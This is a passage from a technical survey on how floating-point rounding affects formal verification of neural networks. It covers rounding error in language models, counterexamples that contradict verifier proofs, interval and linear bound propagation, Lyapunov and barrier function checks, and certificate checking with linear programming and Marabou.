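They then calculated the size of the weights in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and found them so large that they call their worst-case bound "practically vacuous". To measure the actual errors, they ran the model in single precision on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens and compared the results with a double-precision run. The absolute error grew slowly but exponentially with depth in the trained model. In a copy with random weights, it grew more slowly than exponentially, as the theory predicts, and more slowly than the bound.

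The analysis is more useful for single operations, such as normalization. Older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the numbers and then divides by their overall size. Many newer ones use RMSNorm, which only divides. RMSNorm computes the size by adding up squares, which are never negative and so cannot cancel, and every entry of the result therefore has a small relative error whatever the input. LayerNorm has no such guarantee, because subtracting the mean can cancel most of the digits. If the entries are all close to 1,000 and differ from their mean by at most 0.1, a rounding error in the mean is at least 10,000 times as large relative to those differences as it is relative to the mean.

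In trained language models, the vectors given to LayerNorm tend to have one entry far larger than the others. For some inputs of this kind, the error bound for LayerNorm grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of entries, even if the mean is zero. But RMSNorm is not better in every respect, because Budzinskiy and colleagues find that either method can be more sensitive to errors already present in the input, depending on the input and on how one measures the error.

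They also show that long texts are less of a problem than the usual error bound suggests. In the attention step, a function called softmax turns one score per token into weights that sum to 1. With a million tokens, the usual bound on the relative error is about a million times $u$. But if about a hundred tokens carry nearly all the weight and the largest term comes early in the sum, most other terms are too small to change the running total, and leaving them out barely affects the result. In a typical case of this kind, the bound drops to about $140u$ in single precision, a loss of about two decimal digits.

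Some of the same researchers used this kind of local analysis to decide where to use higher precision. In *LAMP*, Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026) simulated GPT-2 XL with only 8 significant digits in the sums that produce the attention scores, then recomputed in single precision the 0.9% of scores whose errors the softmax would magnify most. The output was then as close to that of the single-precision model as if every sum had used 11 digits. Recomputing the same number of scores had no effect when they were chosen at random or by how sensitive they were on their own. The importance of a sum depends on the condition number of the next operation, which varies with the input, so one can't pick the important sums in advance. The method makes the result more accurate, but it doesn't provide a useful bound for the whole network.

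### Worst-case bounds and measured errors

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, needed to know how far strict bounds are from the errors that machines make. They want customers to be able to check that a computing provider ran the model it promised. Two machines that both run the promised model may disagree in the last digits, so customers need to know how large these differences can be to tell them from cheating.

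One approach is to bound the rounding error from a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, rather than from a whole network. For a result that takes $k$ successive roundings, the strict bound is about $ku$, where $u$ is the largest relative error from one rounding. A probabilistic bound treats the rounding errors as random, so that they partly cancel. It is about $4u\sqrt{k}$ and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 10,000 roundings, the bounds are $10{,}000u$ and $400u$.

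They also ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences between the GPUs for each operation, and multiplied these by three to get a threshold. For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, an image network, the errors were about the same size as the bounds. Apart from some spikes, the differences between GPUs stayed roughly level from the first operation to the last instead of growing exponentially.

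Yao and colleagues then tested whether errors within these limits could change a model's answer. For each input, they picked a wrong answer and searched for errors that would make the model give that answer, using one error per operation and keeping each within its limit. They grouped the attempts by how far behind the wrong answer started. The last three columns of the table show the lowest and highest success rates among these groups.

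| Model | Typical measured error | Typical theoretical bound | Answers changed within strict bounds | Within probabilistic bounds | Within measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | up to $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{-3}$ | 15–59% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 6–13% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | about $10^{-5}$ | about $10^{-5}$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

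When the search succeeds within the strict bounds, no proof based on those bounds alone can show that rounding leaves the answer unchanged. For BERT-large, the search succeeded within them in more than half of the attempts in the easiest group. The bounds are correct but too loose to certify many answers that are almost certainly stable.

The measured thresholds have the opposite weakness, because another input or another GPU could exceed them. They are the largest differences seen in a sample, increased by a safety factor. In these tests, no attacks succeeded and there were no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. But comparing GPUs can't reveal an error that they all share. The thresholds suit a commercial dispute, where a rare mistake costs money, but they can't be used in a proof that covers every input.

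### Images that contradict a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed early on that a verifier's result can be false because the deployed network differs from the ideal one. They used MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, which in principle either proves that a network is robust at an image or finds a counterexample. They trained two ordinary networks to be robust, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). From each set, they took 32 images at which MIPVerify had reported the network to be robust.

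Jia and Rinard darkened each image until the verifier only just reported that the network was robust on it. They then searched within the distance that the verifier had declared safe for an image that the deployed network labeled differently. They tested five standard ways of computing the same network, on CPUs and GPUs, and found such an image in 82 of 320 cases (16 of 160 for MNIST and 66 of 160 for CIFAR10). The most vulnerable implementation failed in 32 of its 64 cases. It used the Winograd method, a fast way to compute convolutions that has larger rounding errors. The least vulnerable implementation failed in 8 of 64.

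The attacks relied on atypical images, not on hidden flaws in the networks. Jia and Rinard had altered each image until its distance to a different verdict was almost zero, so that even a tiny error could change the verdict. They succeeded in all 35 cases where the deployed network's remaining lead was below $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the largest lead they overcame was 0.00032. An image with a lead of 0.1 would have been safe from this method. But a robustness proof is supposed to hold for every image it covers, including those an attacker chooses because they are close to a different verdict.

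Some of the 82 failures may come from the verifier's arithmetic rather than the network's, because MIPVerify relies on an optimization solver that also uses floating point.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an *incomplete* verifier, which overestimates the range of possible outputs and so sometimes fails to prove a true property. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its overestimates happened to leave a margin larger than the rounding errors. An incomplete verifier is no guarantee either, since Jia and Rinard could construct a network that CROWN proved robust but that was not robust in any of the five implementations.

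### Bounding the ideal network and bounding the deployed one

Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, and their developers call them sound under floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this soundness still applies to the ideal network. The verifier's bounds enclose the network's exact output, but the machine that runs the network doesn't produce the exact output.

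Because the order of operations can vary, the deployed network is defined as the set of all outputs that a machine might produce for a given input. A guarantee for the ideal network does not imply one for the deployed network, or vice versa. The ideal guarantee requires $f(x) \ge 0$ for every $x$ in a region, while the deployed guarantee requires every possible output to be non-negative for every machine-representable $x$ in that region.

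Many verifiers replace each number with an interval, and after every operation they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The interval can still miss the machine's answer if the verifier does the operations in a different order, as the sum from earlier shows. Suppose a verifier works in single precision and adds from left to right. After the first step, its interval for $2^{24} + 1$ is $[2^{24}, 2^{24} + 2]$. After subtracting $2^{24}$, it has $[0, 2]$, which contains the exact answer 1 and both of the answers that a single-precision machine can give, 0 and 1. If the verifier subtracts first, nothing needs rounding and it gets $[1, 1]$, which contains the exact answer but not the 0 returned by a machine that adds from left to right. If the safety condition is that the result must be at least 0.5, the verifier has then proved a condition that the machine violates.

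Two propositions by Szász and colleagues state this in general for sums. Proposition 6.1 has two parts:

- Whatever order the verifier uses, its interval contains the exact sum.
- If the verifier uses the order that gives the machine's smallest possible result, its lower bound covers every result the machine can give. The same holds for the largest result and the upper bound.

If the machine always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier copies that order, only one result is possible for each input, and the verifier's interval contains it. Proposition 6.2 concerns machines that may add in any order. For every such machine, there is an input and a verifier order for which the interval misses one of the machine's possible results. Networks have the same problem because they contain many sums. More precision in the verifier doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the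 exact answer.

The verifier could remedy this by finding the worst order of addition. Szász and colleagues prove that two natural candidates, adding the numbers from largest to smallest by value or by absolute value, do not always give the smallest result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, in which case a fast method probably does not exist.

A verifier can be sound without computing the exact worst case, though. The error bound for sums given above holds for every order of summation. In the example it is 4, so a verifier could report the interval $[-3, 5]$, which contains every possible result, and would correctly fail to prove the safety condition. This approach requires knowing the machine's precision and accepting wider intervals, which widen further from layer to layer. Methods like Winograd need a separate analysis because they compute different products instead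 of adding the same ones in a different order.

To test the problem in practice, Szász and colleagues altered a digit-recognition network so that its behaviour depends on how the computer does arithmetic. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another did the reverse. A third, run on a GPU with the software library PyTorch, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

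Szász and colleagues ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. No configuration was sound for deployed networks. All ten missed the behaviour that depends on precision and the hardest of three behaviours that depend on the order of operations. All ten detected the easiest of the three, and four detected the middle one, which the researchers attributed to luck. The behaviour that depends on precision did appear in their tests. Floating-point arithmetic also allows the hardest order-dependent behaviour, but it did not appear in any of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size tested.

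### What would close the gap

Altered networks may be poor evidence about ordinary ones, because training is unlikely to produce a network whose accuracy falls from 98% to almost zero when the precision changes. The failures found in ordinary networks are much milder. Jia and Rinard had to search at the very edge of the verified region to find them, and in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's language-model experiment, batching changed only choices that were nearly tied. For developers who trained a network themselves, the realistic risk is a wrong verdict where the margin is close to zero.

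The objection is much weaker when the network comes from someone else. One of the main reasons to verify such a network is to rule out hidden behaviour, and an attacker who knows which machine will run it can hide behaviour from the verifier. Soundness is also a claim about every network the verifier accepts, so a single altered network that it wrongly accepts refutes the claim.

*Fixed-point arithmetic* would remove the dependence on the order of addition. It represents every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Sums are then exact in any order as long as they don't become too large for the format, and the rounding error after a multiplication has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to soundness for deployed networks. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that keeps the floating-point hardware. If every input and weight in a layer is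 a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the machine's error is below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact answer. The resulting network is coarser and may be less accurate or less robust than the original.

Another option is to make the machine always perform operations in the same order. Proposition 6.1 then applies if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Fixing the order in software can add little delay. Yao and colleagues measured an increase of 0.3% for Qwen3-8B with deterministic settings. But they warn that parallel hardware can still reorder operations under such settings, and a different GPU may use a different order. The certificate holds for one configuration, and a software update or a new batch size can invalidate it. Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers should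 at least list the implementations that their results cover.

Jia and Rinard reject the approach of proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, because nothing shows that this margin is enough. A sound version needs a number $E$ that provably limits the difference between the ideal and the deployed output, for every input in the region and every order of arithmetic operations the machine might use. If a verifier then proves $f(x) \ge E$ instead of $f(x) \ge 0$, the deployed output cannot be negative. For a small, shallow network, a proven $E$ may be small enough to be practical. For a deep language model, the proven $E$ is vacuous, like the bound that Budzinskiy and colleagues calculated for GPT-2 XL. Using a measured $E$ instead makes the result an empirical claim about the machines and inputs tested.

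## How does interval arithmetic keep a safety bound true?

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Each operation then returns bounds on all the results it could have. For addition and multiplication, Gao and colleagues give the rules

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d],$$

$$[a,b]\cdot[c,d]=[\min P,\;\max P],\qquad P=\{ac,\;ad,\;bc,\;bd\}.$$

Subtraction pairs opposite ends and gives $[a-d,\;b-c]$.

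A computer can't store most of these bounds exactly, so it rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, which is called outward rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes $\tfrac13 \times 3$. Ordinary rounding gives 0.333 and then 0.999 instead of 1. Outward rounding gives $[0.333,\,0.334]$ and then $[0.999,\,1.01]$, because 1.002 rounds up to 1.01. The interval is wider than it needs to be, but it contains the true answer.

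If the intervals going into an operation contain the true values, so does the one coming out. The last interval therefore contains the true output, and if its lower end is above zero, the true output is too. Rounding can make a proof fail, but it can't make a false proof succeed. (The true output here is that of the ideal network. A machine that adds in a different order needs a separate allowance.)

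### A small network by hand

Most of the networks in this section use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\text{relu}(x),\qquad h_2=\text{relu}(x+1),\qquad y=h_2-h_1+0.5.$$

Suppose the system is safe if $y$ is positive. The intervals are:

- $h_1$ lies in $[0,1]$;
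- $x+1$ lies in $[0,2]$, and so does $h_2$;
- $h_2-h_1$ lies in $[-1,2]$;
- $y$ lies in $[-0.5,\,2.5]$.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation doesn't prove safety, even though the system is safe. The output is $x+1.5$ for negative $x$ and 1.5 otherwise, so it never falls below 0.5. The interval bound is too low because it combines $h_2=0$, which requires $x=-1$, with $h_1=1$, which requires $x=1$. The two intervals don't record that both neurons have the same input.

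An even simpler case is $\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(x)$. This is zero for every $x$, but intervals give $[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1]$.

The looseness builds up with depth. Before the ReLU, the half-width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 5 for every neuron, and no ReLU cuts anything off, ten layers make the interval almost ten million times wider. Rounding adds very little, since in double precision each outward rounding widens an interval by only a few parts in $10^{16}$. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains.

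### Linear bounds and splitting

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on the CROWN method, uses two remedies. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains both.

One remedy is to bound each neuron by straight lines instead of by two numbers. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

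$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the function's graph. If $z$ can't change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and the bound is exact.

In the small network, $x+1$ is never negative, so $h_2$ is exactly $x+1$. The upper line for $h_1$ is $0.5(x+1)$. Substituting both gives

$$y \;\ge\; (x+1)-0.5(x+1)+0.5 \;=\; 0.5x+1,$$

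which is at least 0.5 for every $x$ in the range. This is the true minimum, and it proves that the system is safe. The bound is better because the terms in $x$ partly cancel before the verifier inserts any numbers. For a deep network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. This takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

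Linear bounds are not always enough. If two separate neurons compute the two halves of $\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(x)$, the best lower bound comes from $\alpha=0.5$:

$$0.5x-0.5(x+1)=-0.5.$$

The upper bound is 0.5, so the range has only halved.

The other remedy is to split the input region. If we cut it at zero, both neurons are 0 on the left piece and $x$ on the right piece, so linear bounds give exactly zero on each. Splitting helps much less with plain intervals, which still return $[-1,1]$ on the right piece. With pieces of width $w$, they return $[-w,w]$ wherever $x$ is positive, which never reaches zero.

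*Branch and bound* automates the splitting. The verifier keeps a list of boxes, computes a lower bound for each, removes every box whose bound proves the condition, and halves the others. It can halve a box along its longest side or along the side where the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before splitting, the verifier searches for a counterexample and tries to prove the condition in a single pass. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence of safety or danger.

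The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving every side seven times makes about 16,000 boxes in two dimensions and 4 trillion in six. Verifiers avoid much of this growth by splitting boxes only where they need to. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) found that the regions needing the most splitting were those where the barrier function or the condition on its rate of change was close to zero. A small margin therefore increases computing time as well as reducing tolerance for error.

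The algorithm in the tutorial has no step for outward rounding, so its guarantee strictly holds only for exact arithmetic. Rounding error hardly matters for a lower bound of 0.5, but it could for a bound of $10^{-9}$.

### Verifying a function that training found

A barrier function shows that a system stays out of unsafe states, while a *Lyapunov function* shows that it settles to an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays at rest. The Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly like this.

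Lyapunov and barrier functions must each satisfy an inequality at every state. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) explains that one can train a network to be such a function by sampling states and penalizing violations. The guarantee follows only if the inequality also holds at every unsampled state.

The tutorial puts the Lyapunov condition in a form that a verifier can check. Let $V$ be the learned function, $x'$ the state that follows $x$, and $B$ a box around the equilibrium. For some level $\rho$ and some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, every $x$ in $B$ must satisfy

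$$V(x)\ge\rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\,V(x')\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x'\in B\,\big).$$

Suppose the system starts in the box with $V$ below $\rho$. The second alternative must then hold, so the next state is also in the box and has a smaller $V$. The same argument applies at every later step, and $V$ shrinks toward zero. The condition places no requirement on states where $V$ is $\rho$ or more. This exemption matters because verifiers work on boxes, but the set of states from which the system settles is rarely a box. If $V$ had to decrease everywhere in the box, a good function would often fail the check.

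Once a verifier confirms this inequality, it doesn't matter how the function was trained. Approximate training affects only the chance that the check succeeds.

That chance can be low even when the system seems to work. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for a cart that balances a pole. After the first stage of training, every run passed their test on randomly sampled trajectories, but none passed formal verification. In a second stage, they searched for states that violated the inequality and trained on those. All the runs then passed formal verification.

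A developer can also train the network on the verifier's own bound, since the bound is differentiable in the network's parameters. The tutorial reports that a model for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Why the margin vanishes near the equilibrium

In continuous time, a Lyapunov function must have a negative rate of change everywhere except at the equilibrium. Take the system $\dot x=-x$, which comes to rest at zero, with $V=x^2$. The rate of change is

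$$\dot V = 2x\cdot(-x) = -2x^2.$$

The margin is 0.02 at $x=0.1$ and only 0.000002 at $x=0.001$. Suppose training gets the slope of $V$ slightly wrong, at $2x+0.01$ instead of $2x$. Then $\dot V=-2x^2-0.01x$, which is still negative far from the equilibrium but positive for $x$ between −0.005 and 0.

Even with a perfect $V$, a verifier can't prove that $\dot V$ is strictly negative across a region containing the equilibrium. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) points out that any valid upper bound on $\dot V$ must be at least zero at the equilibrium, because the system doesn't move there. Splitting the region more finely doesn't help, since at least one piece always contains the equilibrium.

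The usual solution is to exclude a small neighbourhood. Li and colleagues (2025) choose two levels $c_1<c_2$ and verify that $V$ decreases wherever it lies between them, and that no trajectory with $V\le c_2$ leaves through the walls of the box. These conditions ensure that every trajectory that starts with $V\le c_2$ enters the set where $V\le c_1$ in finite time and never leaves it. This doesn't prove that the system comes to rest, since it could circle inside the small set forever. For a drone that must hover within a centimetre of a point, a set a millimetre across is good enough.

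If the verifier excludes a plain box around the equilibrium instead, $V$ may rise while the state is inside the box. The guarantee then applies only to a level set of $V$ large enough to contain the whole box. Engineers can often prove separately what happens near the equilibrium, because a smooth system behaves almost linearly there.

Allowing a small tolerance weakens the guarantee in the same way. An example program in the tutorial accepts a function if $V(x')$ is below $0.9\,V(x)+10^{-6}$. As long as the state stays in the box, applying this inequality repeatedly shows that $V$ approaches a level no higher than $10^{-6}/0.1=10^{-5}$, but not that it reaches zero.

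The tutorial also has a theorem for systems with disturbances, which uses similar arithmetic. If a disturbance adds at most $v$ to $V$ at each step, the system stays in the set where $V\le\rho$ as long as $v\le\kappa\rho$ and the state can't jump out of the box. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\rho=1$, the disturbance can add at most 0.1 per step. An engineer could count a deployed controller's rounding errors as part of the disturbance if there is a proven limit on how much they can raise $V$.

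Barrier functions don't have this difficulty at an equilibrium. In continuous time, a barrier function $h$ must satisfy $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ throughout the safe set, for some positive constant $\alpha$. At an equilibrium inside the safe set, $\dot h$ is zero and $h$ is positive, so the condition holds with a margin of $\alpha h$. The margin is more likely to be small at the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is zero.

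### Violations that may be off by δ

The δ-complete procedures of Gao and colleagues either prove that no violation exists or report one that may be off by $\delta$. To check a barrier function, such a procedure searches for a state that violates any of the function's conditions.

Practical solvers use intervals in a method called *branch and prune*, because laying a grid over all the states would be far too slow. Suppose a violation requires $x-y^2=0$, with $x$ in $[1,2]$ and $y$ in $[0,4]$. For $y$ between 2 and 4, $x-y^2$ lies in $[-15,-2]$. This interval excludes zero, so the solver can discard the upper half of the range of $y$. When it can discard nothing more, it halves a box of intervals and tries again.

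If no boxes are left, there is no violation. This answer is exact, because the solver discards a box only when intervals show that it contains no solution. If a box survives and is smaller than a chosen size, the solver reports a possible violation. The size must be small enough that no function in the formula varies by $\delta$ or more across the box. Every point in the box then satisfies the equations to within $\delta$. Gao and colleagues prove that the method is δ-complete exactly when its discarding step meets three requirements:

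- it never enlarges a box;
- it never discards a solution;
- it never keeps a box whose interval excludes zero.

Because of the tolerance, the user must exclude a larger neighbourhood around an equilibrium. For $V=x^2$ in the earlier example, a violation would require $-2x^2\ge0$. Relaxing this by $\delta$ gives $-2x^2\ge-\delta$, which holds whenever $|x|\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With $\delta=0.001$, the solver may report a false alarm anywhere within 0.022 of the equilibrium, so the excluded radius should be larger than that. Making the radius ten times smaller requires making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller. Yarbrough and colleagues report that two tools built on dReal, a widely used solver of this kind, exclude radii of about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$.

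### System sizes and verification times

Li and colleagues (2025) compared dReal with a version of α,β-CROWN that they had extended to bound derivatives. The times below are for learned Lyapunov functions, and the number of dimensions is the number of state variables.

| System | Dimensions | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum (large torque) | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
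| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | – | 209,504 s |

Going from two dimensions to four raised the time from 4 seconds to 21 hours. The quadrotor took 58 hours, and the result was weaker because it shows only that trajectories starting in one particular set never leave it, not that they approach the equilibrium. Li and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories for a quadrotor in three dimensions, which has 12 state variables. All of them converged, but a longer search often still found states that violated the inequality.

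The times for barrier functions are similar. On two benchmarks, Vertovec and colleagues verified networks with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on them. Their hardest benchmark took 36 minutes on an ordinary graphics card and required more than 3 million regions.

Hyperlyve, the tool that Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids much of the splitting by using ReLU networks for $V$. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces. On each piece, $V$ is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether $V$ is positive. The slope of $V$ is constant on each piece, so the verifier needs bounds only for the system's motion. The tool lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel.

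This method found and verified Lyapunov functions for epidemic models with up to ten dimensions. The ten-dimensional model took 77 seconds, while a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller took 53 minutes despite having only four dimensions. In a separate test of verification alone, Hyperlyve checked a finished function for the arm in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN reached the one-hour limit without an answer. *Hyperlyve* (2026), an earlier paper on the tool, describes a test in which α,β-CROWN examined 136 million boxes in one part of the domain without reaching an answer.

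The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how hard a function is to check. The function for the ten-dimensional epidemic model had 107 pieces, and the one for the arm had 3,010. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such functions is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

The excluded radius around the equilibrium is only $10^{-6}$, partly because the margin shrinks more slowly for a function with a sharp point at its minimum. For $\dot x=-x$ at a distance of $10^{-6}$, the margin is $10^{-6}$ with $V=|x|$ but only $2\times10^{-12}$ with $V=x^2$.

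Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that their method is sound, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The algorithm treats a piece as empty if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius below a small tolerance. It would therefore skip a nonempty piece that thin, and $V$ could increase there.

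## Does the solver have to be exact if its answer can be checked?

Most verifiers, including Hyperlyve, round their numbers because exact arithmetic would be far too slow. Like any large program, a verifier may also contain bugs. But a solver can be approximate if it returns evidence for each answer and a much smaller program checks that evidence exactly.

For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, no matter how the factors were found. A mistake in the search may leave the problem unsolved, but a wrong answer will not pass the check.

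If a verifier finds an input that causes a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Evidence that no violation exists is harder to provide because the claim covers infinitely many inputs. Some combinatorial solvers write out a proof as they search, which is called proof logging. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) adds proof logging to branch-and-bound solvers for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. For neural networks, the evidence that no violation exists usually comes from linear programming.

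### Correcting a false lower bound

A *linear program* asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Take

$$\text{minimize } x+y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+2y\ge 4,\quad 3x+y\ge 6,\quad 0\le x,y\le 10.$$

The minimum is 2.8, at $x=1.6$ and $y=1.2$. Multiplying $x+2y\ge4$ by 0.4 and $3x+y\ge6$ by 0.2, then adding the results, gives $x+y\ge2.8$, which proves that no smaller value is possible. The multipliers (0.4, 0.2) solve the *dual* problem, which is to find the multipliers that give the best lower bound.

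Suppose a solver rounds and returns (0.401, 0.2) instead. The suggested lower bound is $0.401\times4+0.2\times6=2.804$, which is false. If safety required $x+y$ to be at least 2.802, this bound would "prove" a condition that fails at the minimum. Adding the multiplied constraints shows what went wrong:

$$1.001x+1.002y\ge2.804.$$

The coefficients of $x$ and $y$ should be at most 1, and they are too large by 0.001 and 0.002. But neither variable can exceed 10, so the excess adds at most 0.03 to the left side. Therefore

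$$x+y\;\ge\;2.804-0.001\times10-0.002\times10\;=\;2.774,$$

which is true. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, proposed this correction. In general, if the problem is to minimize $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$ and $0\le x\le u$, then every vector of multipliers $\lambda\ge0$ gives

$$c^\top x\;\ge\;\lambda^\top b-\sum_j \max\big(0,\,(A^\top\lambda-c)_j\big)\,u_j.$$

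Bad multipliers weaken this bound but never make it false. The check can also use inexact arithmetic, since outward rounding keeps the bound valid.

We can check the solver's $x$ and $y$ too. If it returns (1.61, 1.2), substituting these values shows that both constraints hold, so the minimum is at most 2.81. The solver's answer is therefore within 0.036 of the best possible, and we know this without computing the optimum.

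The method needs tight bounds on the variables. If $x$ and $y$ could be as large as 1,000, the correction would be 3 instead of 0.03, and the lower bound would be −0.196. Without any upper bounds on the variables, the method gives no lower bound. Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, found that 31 of their 59 test problems lacked at least some variable bounds.

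Their own method moves the multipliers toward a point that satisfies the dual constraints with a margin, and stops as soon as the multipliers satisfy them. It doesn't need these bounds. In the example, (0, 0) is such a point, and moving toward it divides both multipliers by 1.002, which gives a lower bound of about 2.798. The method's conditions held in 57 of the 59 problems. The method takes more work to set up, but a solver can reuse the setup for many related problems.

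Checking also gets harder when a problem is badly conditioned. Keil and Jansson (2006) report that rigorous bounds take more computation as a linear program gets closer to having no solution.

Even a short check can contain mistakes. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues report sign errors in the 2004 paper's formulas for constraints with both a lower and an upper limit. The errors don't affect the formula above. On a small investment problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the published scheme gave a supposedly rigorous lower bound of about −3,023, while the corrected scheme gave −18,963. More than thirty papers had cited the original without reporting the errors, and Guilbeau's team noticed them only because their own solver produced contradictory results.

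### The Farkas lemma

A verifier describes a violation by a list of constraints and tries to show that they have no solution. For linear constraints $Av\le b$, the *Farkas lemma* says that exactly one of these is true:

- some $v$ satisfies all the constraints;
- some vector of multipliers $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies $\lambda^\top A=0$ and $\lambda^\top b<0$.

Such a $\lambda$ is a certificate that no solution exists. If a solution $v$ existed, multiplying the constraints by $\lambda$ and adding them would give $0=\lambda^\top Av\le\lambda^\top b<0$, which is impossible. It is harder to prove that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution, but a checker doesn't rely on that half of the lemma.

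Suppose we add $x+y\le2.7$ to the constraints of the linear program. The multipliers 0.4 and 0.2 give $x+y\ge2.8$, so there is no solution. With the rounded multipliers, the terms no longer cancel exactly, and subtracting $x+y\le2.7$ leaves

$$0.001x+0.002y\ge0.104.$$

But the left side is at most 0.03, so this is still a contradiction. The approximate multipliers give an exact proof because the variable bounds limit the effect of the error. If the added constraint were $x+y\le2.79$, the right side would be only 0.014, so there would be no contradiction and the check would fail even though the constraints have no solution. Here too, a small margin can prevent us from getting a proof.

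### Proof trees in Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou writes the linear parts of a network as equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound. A certificate is a list of multipliers for the equations. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives an expression that must equal zero. It then computes the largest value the expression can take within the bounds. If that value is negative, the equations have no solution within the bounds.

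ReLUs are not linear, so Marabou splits the problem into two cases. A ReLU is *active* if it passes its input on unchanged and *inactive* if it outputs zero, and in each case it is linear. The splits form a tree, and every leaf (a case that Marabou doesn't split further) needs its own certificate. Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a small network:

$$f=\text{relu}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=\text{relu}(-2f),$$

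where $x_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ is between −1 and 1. A violation would be an output between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

- If the inner ReLU is inactive, $x_1-x_2$ is at most 0. But it is at least $2-1=1$.
- If the inner ReLU is active and the outer one is inactive, $y$ is 0. But a violation requires at least 0.25.
- If both are active, $-2(x_1-x_2)$ is at least 0. But it is at most −2.

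Every case ends in a contradiction, so no violation exists. The checker has to confirm that each split covers both cases and that each leaf's certificate is valid. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose the splits, and choosing them is most of what makes verification difficult.

Marabou also saves work by tightening bounds. For example, if a ReLU's output can't exceed 5, neither can its input. The Farkas lemma doesn't cover such steps, so the tree records each one as a lemma with its own proof. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

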